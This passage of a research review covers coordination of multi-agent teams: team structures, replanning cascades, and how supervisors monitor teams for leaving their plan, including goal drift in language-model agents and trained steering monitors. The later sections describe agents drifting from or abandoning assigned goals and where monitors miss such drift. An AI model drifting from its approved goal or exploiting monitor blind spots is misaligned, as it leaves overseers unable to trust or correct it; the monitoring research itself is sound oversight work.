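In other tests, Lattimer and colleagues organised the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure did better depended on the task, and the gap was as large as 13 points. Park and colleagues found similar reversals with smaller changes. On legal problems, they compared agents that spoke in turn, each choosing the next speaker, with agents that all answered at once. Speaking in turn was 3.9 points better when every agent knew one of the important facts from the start, but 9.8 points worse when the team included an extra member that knew none.

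Extra agents can harm a group even if they have something to contribute. *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026) describes an experiment in which accuracy peaked early as agents were added, then declined as more joined. Agents added after the peak brought information the group no longer needed and increased disagreement.

### Which structure suits which task

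A single agent is the best starting point when each step depends on the last and all the information fits in one context window. Kim and colleagues' crafting tasks are the clearest example. Within a team, two steps that depend on a shared convention are likewise safer with one agent, as the invoice program shows.

A coordinator can hand out parts of a task and combine the answers when the parts need little from one another, as they did in the financial questions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a reason to expect this arrangement to suit present models. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but they have trouble dealing with long-lived peers when there is no clear hierarchy.

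The case for lateral exchange is strongest in small teams whose members often find things that change what the others should do. It was the fastest arrangement for four sensing stations, and it did best in Kim and colleagues' tests of web research, though by a modest margin. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, also found that flat teams tended to beat hierarchical ones on four tests of commonsense and social reasoning. One model can answer the questions in those tests alone, so the results provide little evidence about teams whose members depend on one another's work.

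When agents depend only on their neighbours, they don't all need to hear everything. The owners of adjacent steps can communicate directly and record their agreements in a shared file that a supervisor can also read. When any agent may need information from any other, every structure has problems. Lateral exchange produces the most traffic, and a single coordinator may receive more than it can handle. A hierarchy would spread that load, and the 1991 experiment with ten stations is a good reason to try one. But ten stations are a small hierarchy, and Liu and colleagues didn't test hierarchical communication in their teams of 50 and 100.

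People may not have to choose the structure at all. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) withdraws his earlier prediction that people would have to design teams of agents much as they build companies. He now regards organising work as one more thing that AI systems can learn. *TeamGym* provides some support for this view. Park and colleagues trained agents by rewarding only the quality of the team's final decision. Agents with a coordinator developed a compact routine for drawing out everyone's information, while those without one became better at choosing who should speak. A supervisor could let a team find its own structure this way, but a person may not be able to follow that structure, even if it produces good decisions.

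To settle which structure is best for larger teams, researchers would have to repeat Durfee and Lesser's comparison with current models and teams of, say, 10, 30 and 100 agents. Every structure would need the same total budget, and coordinators would need real authority over other agents' plans. The single agent should have to gather the information itself, and that work should count against its budget. Researchers should count messages by recipient and record how often an agent acts on a plan that its sender has already changed. They would also need many runs of each structure, because when Destefanis and Aste collected data on the same configuration twice with the same model, the number of messages grew with team size at clearly different rates.

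## Whether one agent's change of plan upsets the others

When one agent changes its plan, a teammate still acting on the old plan may waste some work. If the teammate hears about the change in time, it may have to change its own plan, which can force other agents to change theirs. A replanning cascade is a run of such forced changes. A supervisor has good reason to stop agents from replanning without permission if cascades are common, but such a ban would mostly slow the team down if they are rare.

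### How a change spreads

In the four-station network, suppose A has told B that it will finish their shared strip by time 20. B is waiting for A's track before starting on the middle of the road, and has promised C a track by time 40. Then A picks up strong signals in the far west of its region. They may come from a second vehicle, so A deals with them first and puts off the shared strip until time 35.

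B can no longer expect help at time 20. It decides to process the shared strip itself, so the track it promised C won't be ready until time 50. C had planned to join that track to its own at time 40, so it fills the gap with work further east. When A learns that B has taken over the strip, A drops it from its own plan. A's first change of plan has therefore led it to make a second.

None of the stations made a bad decision. But if the signals in the west turn out to be noise, A will have time for the strip after all, and taking it back would start another round of changes.

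The change spread because B relied on a time that A had announced and had no slack to absorb the delay. A simple model shows how much these two things matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real team. Suppose each change of plan causes *r* further changes on average. The first change causes *r* others, those cause *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total, including the first change, is

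1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

Suppose six agents depend on each plan, and each has a 15% chance of having to change its own plan when that one changes. Then *r* is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and the expected total is 10 changes. If the chance is only 5%, *r* is 0.3 and the expected total is about 1.4. Cutting the number of dependants from six to two, with the chance still at 15%, would also reduce the total to about 1.4.

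The average can mislead a supervisor who watches only a few changes. Even when *r* is 0.9, about 38% of changes upset no other agent (0.85⁶), and the average is as high as 10 because some cascades run much longer. A short trial could easily miss the long cascades.

The model also leaves out cases where one change removes the need for another. If A takes the strip back early enough, B can return to its old plan and C never needs to hear about the change. Real cascades may therefore die out sooner than the formula predicts.

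### Which aircraft should replan

Steeb and colleagues at RAND looked for cascades in their simulated air traffic. When the planned routes of two or more aircraft conflicted, the aircraft chose one of the group to plan and fly a new route. The others kept their routes and sent the details to the chosen aircraft. If it couldn't resolve the whole conflict, it asked another aircraft to try and sent its partly repaired plan as a constraint.

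An aircraft that found a new route had to send it to every aircraft it had told about the old one. This could start a cascade, because each recipient checked the new route against its own and might find a new conflict.

The researchers compared three rules for choosing which aircraft replans. Under the "shared convention", each aircraft applied the same test to the positions, headings and speeds it could sense, so the aircraft could agree without exchanging messages. Under the "least constrained" rule, they exchanged scores for how free each was to change course, which took account of nearby aircraft, remaining fuel, distance from the destination and message load.

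The "most knowledgeable" rule favoured an aircraft that knew a lot about the others' intentions and whose own intentions few others knew. Such an aircraft can check a new route against more of the traffic, and its changes of course upset fewer expectations. Steeb and colleagues summed up the second advantage in the adage "Don't do the unexpected".

They tested the rules in eight scenarios that varied in the number of aircraft, the time pressure and the difficulty of the conflicts. The table shows averages over the eight. Separation errors are near misses and collisions.

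| Rule for choosing who replans | Messages per aircraft | Processing time per aircraft (seconds) | Separation errors per scenario | Fuel used (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared convention | 10.9 | 1,265 | 4.3 | 96 |
| Least constrained | 28.6 | 1,726 | 1.4 | 108 |
| Most knowledgeable | 28.2 | 1,651 | 2.3 | 101 |

The shared convention required the fewest messages and the least computing, but it led to about three times as many errors as the least-constrained rule. It worked well in easy scenarios and failed quickly when three or four aircraft were in conflict at once. In those cases, the least-constrained rule tended to pick an aircraft at the edge of the group, which had more room to manoeuvre.

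Steeb and colleagues expected that one new route could set off "a vicious propagation of changes", with each recipient finding new conflicts, replanning and sending out another route. The least constrained rule should have been especially prone to this, because it led to a particularly large number of retransmitted routes. It did cause a few cascades, but fewer than the researchers had expected. It also had the lowest error rate, so a supervisor who judged the rules by how many changes the aircraft announced would have rejected the safest one.

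This is encouraging but limited evidence that agents can announce many changes without setting off cascades. The researchers called their experiments rudimentary and gave no count of cascades from which to estimate *r*. The error rates amount to about 34, 11 and 18 errors over all eight scenarios, so one bad scenario could account for much of the gap between the least constrained and most knowledgeable rules. The researchers also assumed that every message arrived intact.

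Some features of the design probably limited cascades. Only one aircraft at a time replanned in each conflict. If an aircraft was about to repair its route when a new plan arrived from another, it first checked whether the conflict still existed, which avoided some unnecessary changes. Each aircraft could also send at most five messages in 15 seconds. A team without such restraints might do worse. An aircraft's route also stops mattering to the others once the aircraft leaves the airspace, whereas a decision in shared software can affect everything that agents later build on it.

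The rule of choosing the most knowledgeable aircraft to replan worked best when two or three aircraft were in conflict and few solutions existed. An aircraft that replanned successfully was then less likely to create new conflicts and had fewer others to inform. But each time an aircraft replanned, it learned more about the others' plans and became more likely to be chosen again. If it then failed in a crowded situation, it had to hand over to an aircraft that knew little about the surrounding traffic, often with catastrophic results. A team that always sends its difficult changes to one well-informed agent may have no good substitute if that agent fails.

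A later, more limited set of tests separated the planning from the flying. The aircraft that knew most about the traffic worked out the new route, and the one with the most room to manoeuvre flew it. This often worked when the parts of the job were easy to separate. However, it took two rounds of negotiation instead of one, and the two aircraft had to coordinate closely.

### Thresholds and cushions

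Even when agents have agreed who should replan, they have to decide whether a change is worth announcing. *Predictability Versus Responsiveness* (Durfee and Lesser, 1988) describes this as a balance between being predictable enough for other agents to plan around and being responsive enough to deal with surprises. An agent whose plan changes can either spend time revising its partial global plans or continue with slightly outdated ones.

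One way to favour predictability is to set a deviation threshold and have agents tell nobody about changes smaller than that. Lesser explains that agents using partial global planning didn't need to update their joint plans when a goal's expected finishing time changed only slightly. Suppose the threshold is 3 time units and A has promised B its track by time 20. If A expects to finish at time 22, it says nothing and B waits 2 more units. If A expects to finish at time 25, it tells B, and B can decide what to do in the meantime.

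With a threshold, other agents work with information that is slightly wrong. To limit this error, an agent should measure the deviation from the last plan it announced. If A instead compares each new estimate only with the one before, its finishing time could slip from 20 to 22, then to 24 and 26, without any step exceeding the threshold, and B would still expect the track at time 20.

A designer can also put a time cushion into the plan by having agents overestimate how long their work will take. If A expects to finish at time 20, it might promise the track by time 24. A delay of up to four units then makes no difference to B, whose information is still correct. But when A finishes on time, the track may lie unused until time 24 while B completes whatever it had planned to do in the meantime. Unlike a threshold, which loses the team time when something goes slightly wrong, a cushion can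 lose time even when everything goes well.

According to Lesser, both methods save messages and planning time but make coordination less precise. In the simple model, a cushion makes another agent less likely to need to change its plan, while a threshold may only make it less likely to find out that it needs to. So a supervisor can't assume that a team with a high threshold is well coordinated just because its agents rarely replan.

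Durfee and Lesser tested more and less responsive coordination strategies on a simulated network. Lesser and Corkill report that a less responsive strategy could do better because high responsiveness added overhead and delays. In one case, it did better even when the researchers left these out, because the more responsive agents changed their coordination on every cycle and so kept backtracking on work they had begun.

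That case is a stronger argument against constant replanning than the number of messages replanning requires, because faster computers and networks would not remove the problem. However, it is a single case from an interpretation task, where poor coordination only wastes time. The right threshold also depends on how regular the work is. Lesser notes a tension between letting an agent take opportunities as they arise and keeping its plan predictable. Partial global planning assumed that agents could estimate how long their goals would take and would generally pursue them in the order planned. A station whose best course of action changes every few moments doesn't meet that assumption, and a high threshold would leave its neighbours relying on a plan it had long since abandoned.

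### Why slower changes can help

The backtracking in that experiment resembles the problem of traffic lights that all adjust to one another at once. Lesser and Brooks studied this problem in 1979 and called it "simultaneous-update uncertainty".

Stations A and B could have the same trouble over their shared strip. Suppose each sees that the other also plans to process it, and both drop it to avoid duplication. Each then sees that neither is covering it, and both take it up again. They could repeat this indefinitely as long as they act at the same moment.

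A random delay would probably break the pattern. Suppose each station waits 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of time, chosen at random, then drops the strip unless it has heard that the other already has. If messages arrive within one unit, the stations clash only when they choose the same delay. The chance of that is 1 in 4, and the chance of three clashes in a row is 1 in 64.

Cesar Fernandez and colleagues found a similar benefit in constraint satisfaction problems, where each agent chooses its part of a solution under rules that link the parts. An example is a timetable that must not put one teacher in two rooms at once. In an extended version of their review, Lesser and Corkill report that Fernandez's team had agents add random delays to their outgoing messages. The delays could improve performance and robustness while reducing network load.

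Lesser and Corkill's explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that agents that update slowly can build consistent pieces of the solution. The larger such a piece is, the more it restricts the rest of the solution, which leaves the agents fewer possibilities to search. If agents keep switching to whatever looks best at the moment, these pieces break up before they can be of much use. Researchers on multi-agent learning have similarly found that when each agent learns more slowly or predictably, the others have a steadier situation to learn from, and the group can reach a better solution sooner. The limited formal analysis that Lesser and Corkill know of comes from research on learning and covers only two interacting agents.

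Waiting also gives an agent time to discover that it was wrong. One early remedy for distraction in Lesser's laboratory was for an agent to hold back a result until it had done more work and could better judge whether the result was valid. In the example at the start, A might have waited two or three units before postponing the strip. If the western signals had turned out to be noise in that time, B and C would not have had to change anything. The delay has to be short compared with the time others need to react, and delaying a warning that two aircraft are about to collide makes no sense.

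Sometimes one agent needs to resolve a chain of changes. Lesser and Corkill describe a method by Mailler and Lesser in which one agent temporarily takes control of a group whose parts conflict. If the group can resolve its conflict only by breaking a constraint with agents outside it, the method sets up a larger central problem that includes those agents' constraints. Central control therefore expands only as far as the conflict does. According to Lesser and Corkill, this made backtracking less likely because agents could work out the consequences of a change together instead of discovering them one after another.

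Slack may explain why elaborate coordination is most useful at moderate workloads, the "sweet spot" described in the extended review. An agent with little to do can absorb a teammate's delay, and one with a long backlog can do another job while it waits. At moderate workloads, a change is more likely to disrupt a teammate's work, and the team still has enough freedom to find a better arrangement.

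Lesser and Corkill suspect that coordination has something like a phase transition, where difficulty rises abruptly once conditions pass a certain point. The simple model behaves similarly. Raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.4 adds about a quarter of a change to the expected total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten changes. Real teams may not behave like this, but the resemblance is a reason for a supervisor to test a team at the workload it will actually face, because a trial at half that load might show no sign of trouble.

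### Flexible schedules and safe changes

Thresholds and delays work best when small changes have small effects. The Coordinators programme, which DARPA funded in the 2000s, dealt with missions in which a small change often had large effects. It aimed to build software to help units in the field adapt their plans as the situation changed. Agents began with a schedule, but actions could overrun or fail, and important new tasks could appear during the mission. Each agent knew only about its own actions and the tasks connected with them.

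*Predictability & Criticality Metrics for Coordination in Complex Environments* (Maheswaran, Szekely and colleagues, 2008) describes how a small delay could ruin a mission of this kind. It uses a version of the TÆMS notation, in which some tasks succeed only if all their parts do. If one part finishes too late, the whole task scores zero, and so does any task that needed it to succeed first. Two plans that differ only in the start time of one action can therefore have very different results, and a threshold measured in minutes could allow a delay that ruins the mission.

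The Criticality-Sensitive Coordination (CSC) system first made the schedule less brittle. The original schedule gave each action an exact start time, which an agent could easily miss if an earlier action overran, so CSC widened the exact times into intervals. For example, a truck due to leave at time 20 might leave at any time from 20 to 26. If another agent had to load it first and finished at time 23, the truck could leave then without anyone revising the plan. The agents still exchanged messages to check whether a result was ready or whether everyone was in place for a joint action.

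Several agents may share the slack in a schedule. Suppose a fuel crew and then a loading crew must prepare an aircraft to leave by time 30. They expect to finish by time 24, which leaves 6 units to spare. If each crew believes it may take up to 4 units longer than planned, both can stay within their limits and the aircraft may still not be ready until time 32. Whoever sets the intervals has to divide the 6 units between the crews, for example by giving each 3.

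In CSC, Maheswaran and colleagues also limited agents to "predictable" changes, meaning kinds of change whose consequences the agents could work out reliably. Agents chose among these changes using "criticality metrics", each of which measured one specific danger or opportunity for the whole mission. Agents had to be able to update these metrics before a decision was due. The metrics also had to stay small as the team grew, or exchanging them would have taken too long.

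The paper's main example is an idle agent. It may add one action to its own schedule if that action can start immediately and no scheduled action is running or ready to start. The new action has low priority, so the agent abandons it as soon as a scheduled action is ready. An agent can therefore use its idle time without delaying the others.

The extra action could still do harm in another way, because completing one task in these missions could make another impossible. For example, a team that blows up a bridge to stop an enemy may also cut off its own supplies. Agents therefore used "backbone" and "backbreaker" values to judge which available actions were most important to add and which to avoid.

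In an independent evaluation of four systems, CSC had an average normalised score of 98. The other three, one of them a simple baseline, scored between 56 and 80, and only CSC clearly beat the baseline. One competitor used flexible scheduling, and another used distributed Markov decision processes, a mathematical method for choosing actions when their outcomes are uncertain.

Flexible scheduling alone was evidently not enough to produce a large advantage. CSC's stricter choice of changes may explain its lead, but the evaluation compared whole systems, so it can't show how much that feature contributed. Maheswaran and colleagues also acknowledge that the best change may lie outside the set their agents are allowed to consider. An agent limited to safe changes will sometimes miss a better plan, and it may need help when no safe change is good enough.

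### Cascades in teams of language-model agents

A supervisor applying these results to a team of language-model agents would want to know the team's *r*. The studies of such teams by Destefanis and Aste and by Kim and colleagues don't provide it. Destefanis and Aste counted messages, which may not have changed any agent's plan. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra computing, which could have many causes besides changes of plan.

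In shared code, *r* probably depends strongly on what an agent changes. Suppose six agents are writing modules that use a price calculation written by a seventh. The six don't need to do anything if the seventh makes the calculation faster without changing its results, but they all have to change their code if it starts returning prices in cents instead of euros. An average over both kinds of change would be of very little use to a supervisor.

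Too little replanning can also be a problem. When Destefanis and Aste's teams of eight failed to agree on rounding in the invoice program, one agent's decision should have changed another's work but didn't. A supervisor who counted only cascades of plan changes might have thought those teams were stable.

A team could estimate *r* by recording what prompted each change of plan. Suppose its agents make 40 changes in a day, and 28 of them are responses to another agent's change. Then *r* is 28/40 = 0.7. The other 12 are original changes, each of which led to 3.3 changes on average, including itself, which matches the formula. The team would also need to count different kinds of change separately and check whether the finished parts fit together.

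Agents may be wrong about why they changed their plans, so an experiment would give better evidence than their explanations. Researchers could delay one agent by a fixed amount, then compare the number of plan changes with the number in runs without the delay. Researchers would need many runs of each kind because language-model agents often behave differently from one run to the next.

### What agents may change alone

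A supervisor should decide whether an agent may replan by looking at how the change would affect other agents, since the size of the change can be misleading. B can test its candidate tracks in any order, as long as it delivers the promised track within the agreed interval. A coding agent can rewrite the inside of a function without changing how the function behaves. Much local replanning is like this, and asking for approval each time would slow the team down without preventing cascades.

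Idle agents can also take on extra work if they can drop it at once and it affects nothing that other agents use. A coding agent might write more tests in its own copy of the program. Editing the shared copy would not qualify, because other agents could start to rely on the change before anyone had checked it.

If a change would alter a promised result, overrun an interval or break a shared convention, the agent should tell those affected before it acts. One agent should then replan while the others keep to their plans. The RAND results suggest choosing the agent with the most room to change when many agents are involved, and the agent that knows most about the others' plans when only two or three are involved and few solutions exist. Agents should report a serious danger immediately, whatever the threshold for reporting ordinary delays.

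The supervisor should keep control of changes to the team's goals, its limits and which parts of the problem it covers. Station B should not be able to stop watching the middle of the road without the supervisor's approval, even if no other station objects. Actions that the team can't undo also need approval, unless the supervisor has already agreed to them for a particular situation.

It also makes sense to limit how far a chain of changes can run before somebody intervenes. A supervisor might decide that when a change comes back to the agent that started it, or has led to four others, the agents involved must leave their plans as they are until a coordinator settles the matter. The figure of four is arbitrary, and the supervisor should replace it with one based on experience with the team.

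Agents can follow this rule only if they have a safe way to wait. Coding agents can usually stop where they are, but aircraft on conflicting courses can't, so they need to know in advance which of them will turn if the coordinator doesn't answer. The shared convention in RAND's experiment was a poor rule for crowded airspace, but it would be a reasonable fallback for two aircraft because they can follow it without exchanging messages.

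## How to detect that a team has left its plan

Limits on what agents may change on their own only work if somebody notices when an agent exceeds them. An agent can leave the plan without knowing it, for example because it missed a message, so requiring agents to report dropped goals isn't enough. Somebody also has to compare what the team is doing with what it should be doing, and the two can differ in three places.

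### Three gaps

A reporting gap is a difference between the plan an agent has published and the plan it is following. Suppose station B has told the others that it is processing the middle of the road, but has since switched to the strip it shares with C. B may not have updated its published plan yet, or the change may have been below its threshold for reporting.

An agreement gap is a difference between two agents' pictures of the joint plan. If B announces its move and the message reaches C but not A, C's partial global plan has B on the strip while A's still has B in the middle. Such gaps are normal, and Durfee and Lesser designed the method in *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers* to produce satisfactory cooperation even where complete agreement was impossible. A supervisor should therefore ask how long a gap lasts and what work it affects.

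An intention gap is a difference between the joint plan and what the supervisor intended. It can exist without either of the other gaps. Suppose the supervisor has approved a plan in which agent A maps the western part of the road, B the middle and C the eastern part. A's readings are poor, so A proposes to help C, and B and C accept.

| Station | What it told the others | What it is doing | What the supervisor intended |
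|---|---|---|---|
| A | East | East | West |
| B | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| C | East | East | East |

All three stations are doing what they announced and have the same view of the joint plan, but none of them is mapping the west. They can't detect this by comparing their plans with one another, because those plans agree. Somebody has to compare the joint plan with a record of what the supervisor approved.

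### Comparing progress with predictions

Agents using partial global planning predict when they will produce results and how confident they will be in them. A monitor can compare these predictions with what happens. If agent B expected to have a reliable track by time 20 but has only a doubtful one at time 30, the work has not gone to plan. A result that arrives much too early is also worth checking, because the agent may have skipped part of the work.

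This check needs little information, but a late result doesn't show what caused the delay. B may have left the plan, or it may have received unusually noisy data. An agent can also do the wrong work on time, as A could in the example above by delivering its eastern tracks when it said it would.

The monitor should compare progress against the predictions in the plan the supervisor approved. If it uses each agent's latest estimates instead, an agent that keeps revising them will always appear to be on schedule.

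### Watching teammates for disagreement

In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, Kaminka and Tambe (2011) studied failures in the simulated helicopter teams that Tambe's group had built. In one mission, two attackers and a scout were to fly to a way-point, where the attackers would land while the scout went ahead. One attacker flew on with the scout because its sensor failed to register the way-point. In another mission, an attacker missed the scout's radio message calling it forward and stayed behind indefinitely.

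The researchers collected dozens of similar reports from the helicopter teams and from simulated football. The agents never noticed the failures, because each took silence to mean that the others were still acting with it. People watching the display usually saw quickly that something was wrong, even if they didn't know what.

Kaminka and Tambe had agents do something similar. A monitoring agent has a library of the team's plans and lists every plan that could explain what each teammate is doing. For example, a landed attacker may be waiting at the way-point, or headquarters may have ordered it to halt. A scout flying ahead may be looking for the enemy beyond the way-point, or may not have noticed the way-point at all. The monitor compares the agents' plans level by level, starting at the most general. If two agents' plans differ at a level where the whole team should share a plan, it reports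 a failure.

Since behaviour is often ambiguous, the monitor needs a rule for choosing between possible combinations of plans. The researchers rank the combinations by coherence:

coherence = number of agents / number of different plans.

A team's coherence is the number of agents divided by the number of different plans they are following. Three agents have a coherence of 3 if they share one plan, 1.5 if they are following two, and 1 if each has its own. A monitor that infers plans from behaviour may find several combinations that fit. If it chooses the most coherent one, it counts its teammates as agreeing whenever their behaviour allows it, so it never raises a false alarm but misses disagreements that look like agreement. Choosing the least coherent one catches every disagreement but also reports some that don't exist.

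The researchers tested both rules on the way-point mission. Each of the three helicopters could see the way-point or miss it, which gave eight cases. The helicopters ended up with different plans in six of them.

| Monitoring agent | Assumption when behaviour is ambiguous | Disagreements caught (of 6) | False alarms (in 2 cases of agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Teammates agree | 4 | 0 |
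| Attacker | Teammates disagree | 6 | 2 |
| Scout | Teammates agree | 6 | 0 |

The scout flies ahead whether or not it has seen the way-point, so the attacker can't tell from watching it whether the two agree. Kaminka and Tambe prove that no fixed rule based on coherence alone lets a single monitor in this position avoid both misses and false alarms. But the monitor can apply both rules and investigate only when they conflict, which happened in four of the eight cases.

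The scout had an easier task, because the attackers fly until they see the way-point and then land. A "key agent" for two plans is one whose behaviour visibly differs between them. If every pair of team plans has a key agent and all members watch the key agents, at least one member will notice any disagreement and nobody will raise a false alarm. Distributed monitoring can therefore succeed where one central monitor fails, even though each member uses only the simple rule that assumes agreement.

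The proof requires that an agent's true plan always be among the monitor's candidates. It also covers only teams with no subteams that have their own joint plans.

Before work starts, a supervisor can check, for each pair of plans, whether any agent's behaviour would reveal which one the team was following. If no agent's behaviour would, the agents should confirm the plan by message. For example, a coding agent reading files looks much the same whether it is preparing the approved repair or a different one.

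A monitor may detect a failure and still misunderstand it. In one test, both attackers were waiting because they hadn't received the scout's message. The scout detected that they weren't following the same plan as itself, but wrongly concluded that they were obeying an order to halt.

Monitoring for disagreement also misses intention gaps. In one of the eight cases, all three helicopters fail to see the way-point and fly on together. They are no longer carrying out the mission, but they still agree with each other. In the radio mission, if the scout never finds the enemy, it may search forever while the attackers wait, again without any disagreement. A check against predicted times should catch both failures.

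Agents can also fail by making the same choice, as when two aircraft on conflicting courses both decide to detour. For such cases, Kaminka and Tambe reverse the test, so the monitor reports agents that have chosen alike. Assuming agreement then catches every failure and assuming disagreement prevents false alarms, which is the opposite of what each rule does when agents are supposed to agree. The guarantee for distributed monitoring does not apply to the reversed test.

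A supervisor with complete logs of the agents' plans doesn't have to infer those plans from behaviour. The researchers used logs of simulated football games to measure how long a subteam took to agree again after one player switched plans. In games of 6,000 time steps, the defenders of their 1997 team took an average of 57.5 steps without communication and 6.8 with it. The 1998 defenders, who knew more about what was happening around them, took 13.0 and 4.0. By tracking this average, a supervisor could notice when agents start taking longer to agree again, even if they always do eventually.

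### Listening to routine messages

A supervisor may not be able to watch agents that run on distant machines. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a simulated evacuation by 11 to 20 agents from several research groups. During trials, operators in different states sometimes had to make frantic phone calls to learn whether the system was working. If 11 agents had reported at regular intervals, they would have sent about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run. Reporting each change of step instead would have taken about 2,000. The agents exchanged only about 100 messages in their ordinary work.

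The researchers built a system called Overseer to infer the team's state from those 100 messages. It has a copy of the team's plan and an estimate of how long each step takes. When one helicopter announces that its subteam is starting a step, Overseer assumes the other members have started it too. It also learns from earlier runs which changes the agents normally announce. If they normally announce the end of a flight, their silence suggests they are still flying.

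At 22 to 45 points in each run, the researchers compared Overseer's best guess with what the team was actually doing. When Overseer tracked each agent separately, it was right less than 4% of the time. With all its methods combined, it was right 84% of the time on average, and between 72% and 97% in individual runs.

Five novices who read the same messages did clearly worse than Overseer. The one expert, Kaminka himself, did worse than Overseer in two of three runs and much better in the third. When the researchers hid a tenth of the messages from Overseer, its accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points in two runs and by slightly more than 10 in the third.

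These figures measure how well Overseer followed a team through its plan, which is easier than detecting that the team has left it. To save computation, Overseer treats each subteam as a unit, so it can't represent two members following different plans. Extra checks let it detect many such disagreements. It also assumes that the messages are truthful, which a supervisor of language-model agents may not be able to assume.

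Overseer learned its message predictions from successful runs, so they were less useful in two runs where more agents crashed or stopped responding. Its estimates of how long steps take were more useful than the message predictions in those two runs but less useful in most others, because the speed of a mission varied with its details and with the load on the computers. A monitor that uses both methods has some protection when either fails.

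### Goal drift in language-model agents

Language-model agents rarely have a fixed library of plans for a monitor to use. Researchers have instead given them a clear goal and measured how far their actions depart from it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The models had standing instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging them to consider the environment. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. For a fully invested fund, it is the share of the money in stocks that don't serve the goal, so a fund with 30% in such stocks scores 0.3.

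An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its goal. The newer models, all from 2025, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with the record of its work in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its drift and generally moved further from the goal over the next ten steps. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

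All the models in this test inherited the same drifted run, so the results may partly reflect that run's peculiarities. The effect was also much weaker in a second simulation, where models ordered an emergency room queue and most recovered fully. Still, replacing a drifting agent with a better one may not end the drift if the replacement reads its predecessor's full history. It is probably safer to give the new agent the approved plan and a checked account of the work so far.

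In a related test, the goal changed partway through from cutting emissions to making a profit. Many models that took over from GPT-4o-mini put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks the fund already held. A monitor that checked only their latest purchases would have missed this, so monitors need to check the state of the work as well as each new action.

Unclear instructions can also make an agent appear to drift. GPT-5-mini did not fully pursue the profit goal until the researchers told it explicitly to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, for that goal.

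An agent that isn't carrying out its plan may have abandoned it or may be applying it to the wrong thing. For example, B has abandoned its plan if it stops building tracks, and has misapplied the plan if it builds them for the wrong stretch of road. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to separate these failures in an agent that played interactive puzzle games. The agent had an external store for its current plan and a separate record linking each goal to the objects it concerned, and Arjmandi could switch off either one.

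To measure drift with the plan store switched off, the software computed the plan the full system would have made and hid it from the agent. Switching off the store raised the abandonment rate from 0.00 to 1.00 and left the misapplication rate at 0.00. Switching off the links between goals and objects changed neither rate, because ordinary code was already checking the agent's targets.

The main result comes from only one game, with three runs per condition, and one of the runs without the store produced no score. No agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs. An agent that never saw the hidden plan could hardly have followed it, so the jump to 1.00 is weak evidence of how often agents abandon plans they have been given.

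Distinguishing abandonment from misapplication is still useful because they need different remedies. To help prevent abandonment, a supervisor can keep the plan outside the agent's context and have the agent consult it at each step. Code that checks which file or account an action will affect helps against misapplication. Before applying either remedy, the supervisor should test the detector on work known to be sound. An early fault in Arjmandi's software assigned 96 actions in a single run to the wrong objects, which made it look as if the agent had drifted.

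### Agents trained to correct drift

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained one agent to watch others and intervene. The steering agent first quickly judges whether an intervention is worthwhile. If the estimated value is high enough, it reasons at more length and writes guidance for the agent it is watching. For training, the researchers returned to points in earlier runs, tried several interventions at each, and compared the results with those from not intervening.

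They tested it on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that answered questions by searching. A typical failure was to keep searching a topic after finding the information it needed. The trained steering agent intervened about once per question and raised the average score on seven sets of questions from 42.70 to 49.36, a gain of 6.66 points. Without the training, it raised the score by only 1.84 points. An agent that planned the work in advance and one that checked the answer afterwards, both given the same training, raised the score by about 3 and 2 points respectively.

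In a team with five roles, the steering agent saw only what each agent handed to the next. It could add a note or send the work back.

| Steering in the five-role team | Change in score | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at about a quarter of turns | −1.04 | 13.5 |
| Trained, at about a quarter of turns | +3.90 | 10.4 |
| Untrained, at every handoff | −7.14 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at every handoff | +5.34 | 11.9 |

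The untrained agent did more harm the more often it intervened, and it made the team take more than twice as many turns. A supervisor who adds a monitor that can reject work should therefore measure whether the team does better with the monitor than without it.

The gains don't show how accurately the steering agent detects drift. Its training rewarded better answers, and it used a stronger model than the searcher, so some of its guidance may have helped answer the question rather than correct drift. The tests also used questions with correct answers and didn't measure whether an agent stayed within a supervisor's limits, which it can break while still answering correctly.

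### False alarms and missed drift

When drift is rare, even a good detector may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 pieces of work, and the agents have drifted in 20 of them. The supervisor can choose between two settings, with invented figures:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if there is drift | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of an alarm if there is none | 5% | 1% |
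| Drifted pieces caught, of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms, from 980 sound pieces | 49 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 27% | 58% |

At the sensitive setting, the monitor raises no alarm on 95% of the sound work, but nearly three in four of its alarms are false, so a supervisor may start to ignore it. At the strict setting, most alarms are real, but the monitor misses 6 drifted pieces instead of 2.

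The better choice depends on how much harm a missed case of drift would do. The sensitive setting produces 43 more alarms and catches 4 more cases. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the extra alarms take 215 minutes, or about 54 minutes for each extra case caught. This is worthwhile if the drift could delete a customer's records, but probably not if it would only waste a few minutes of computing.

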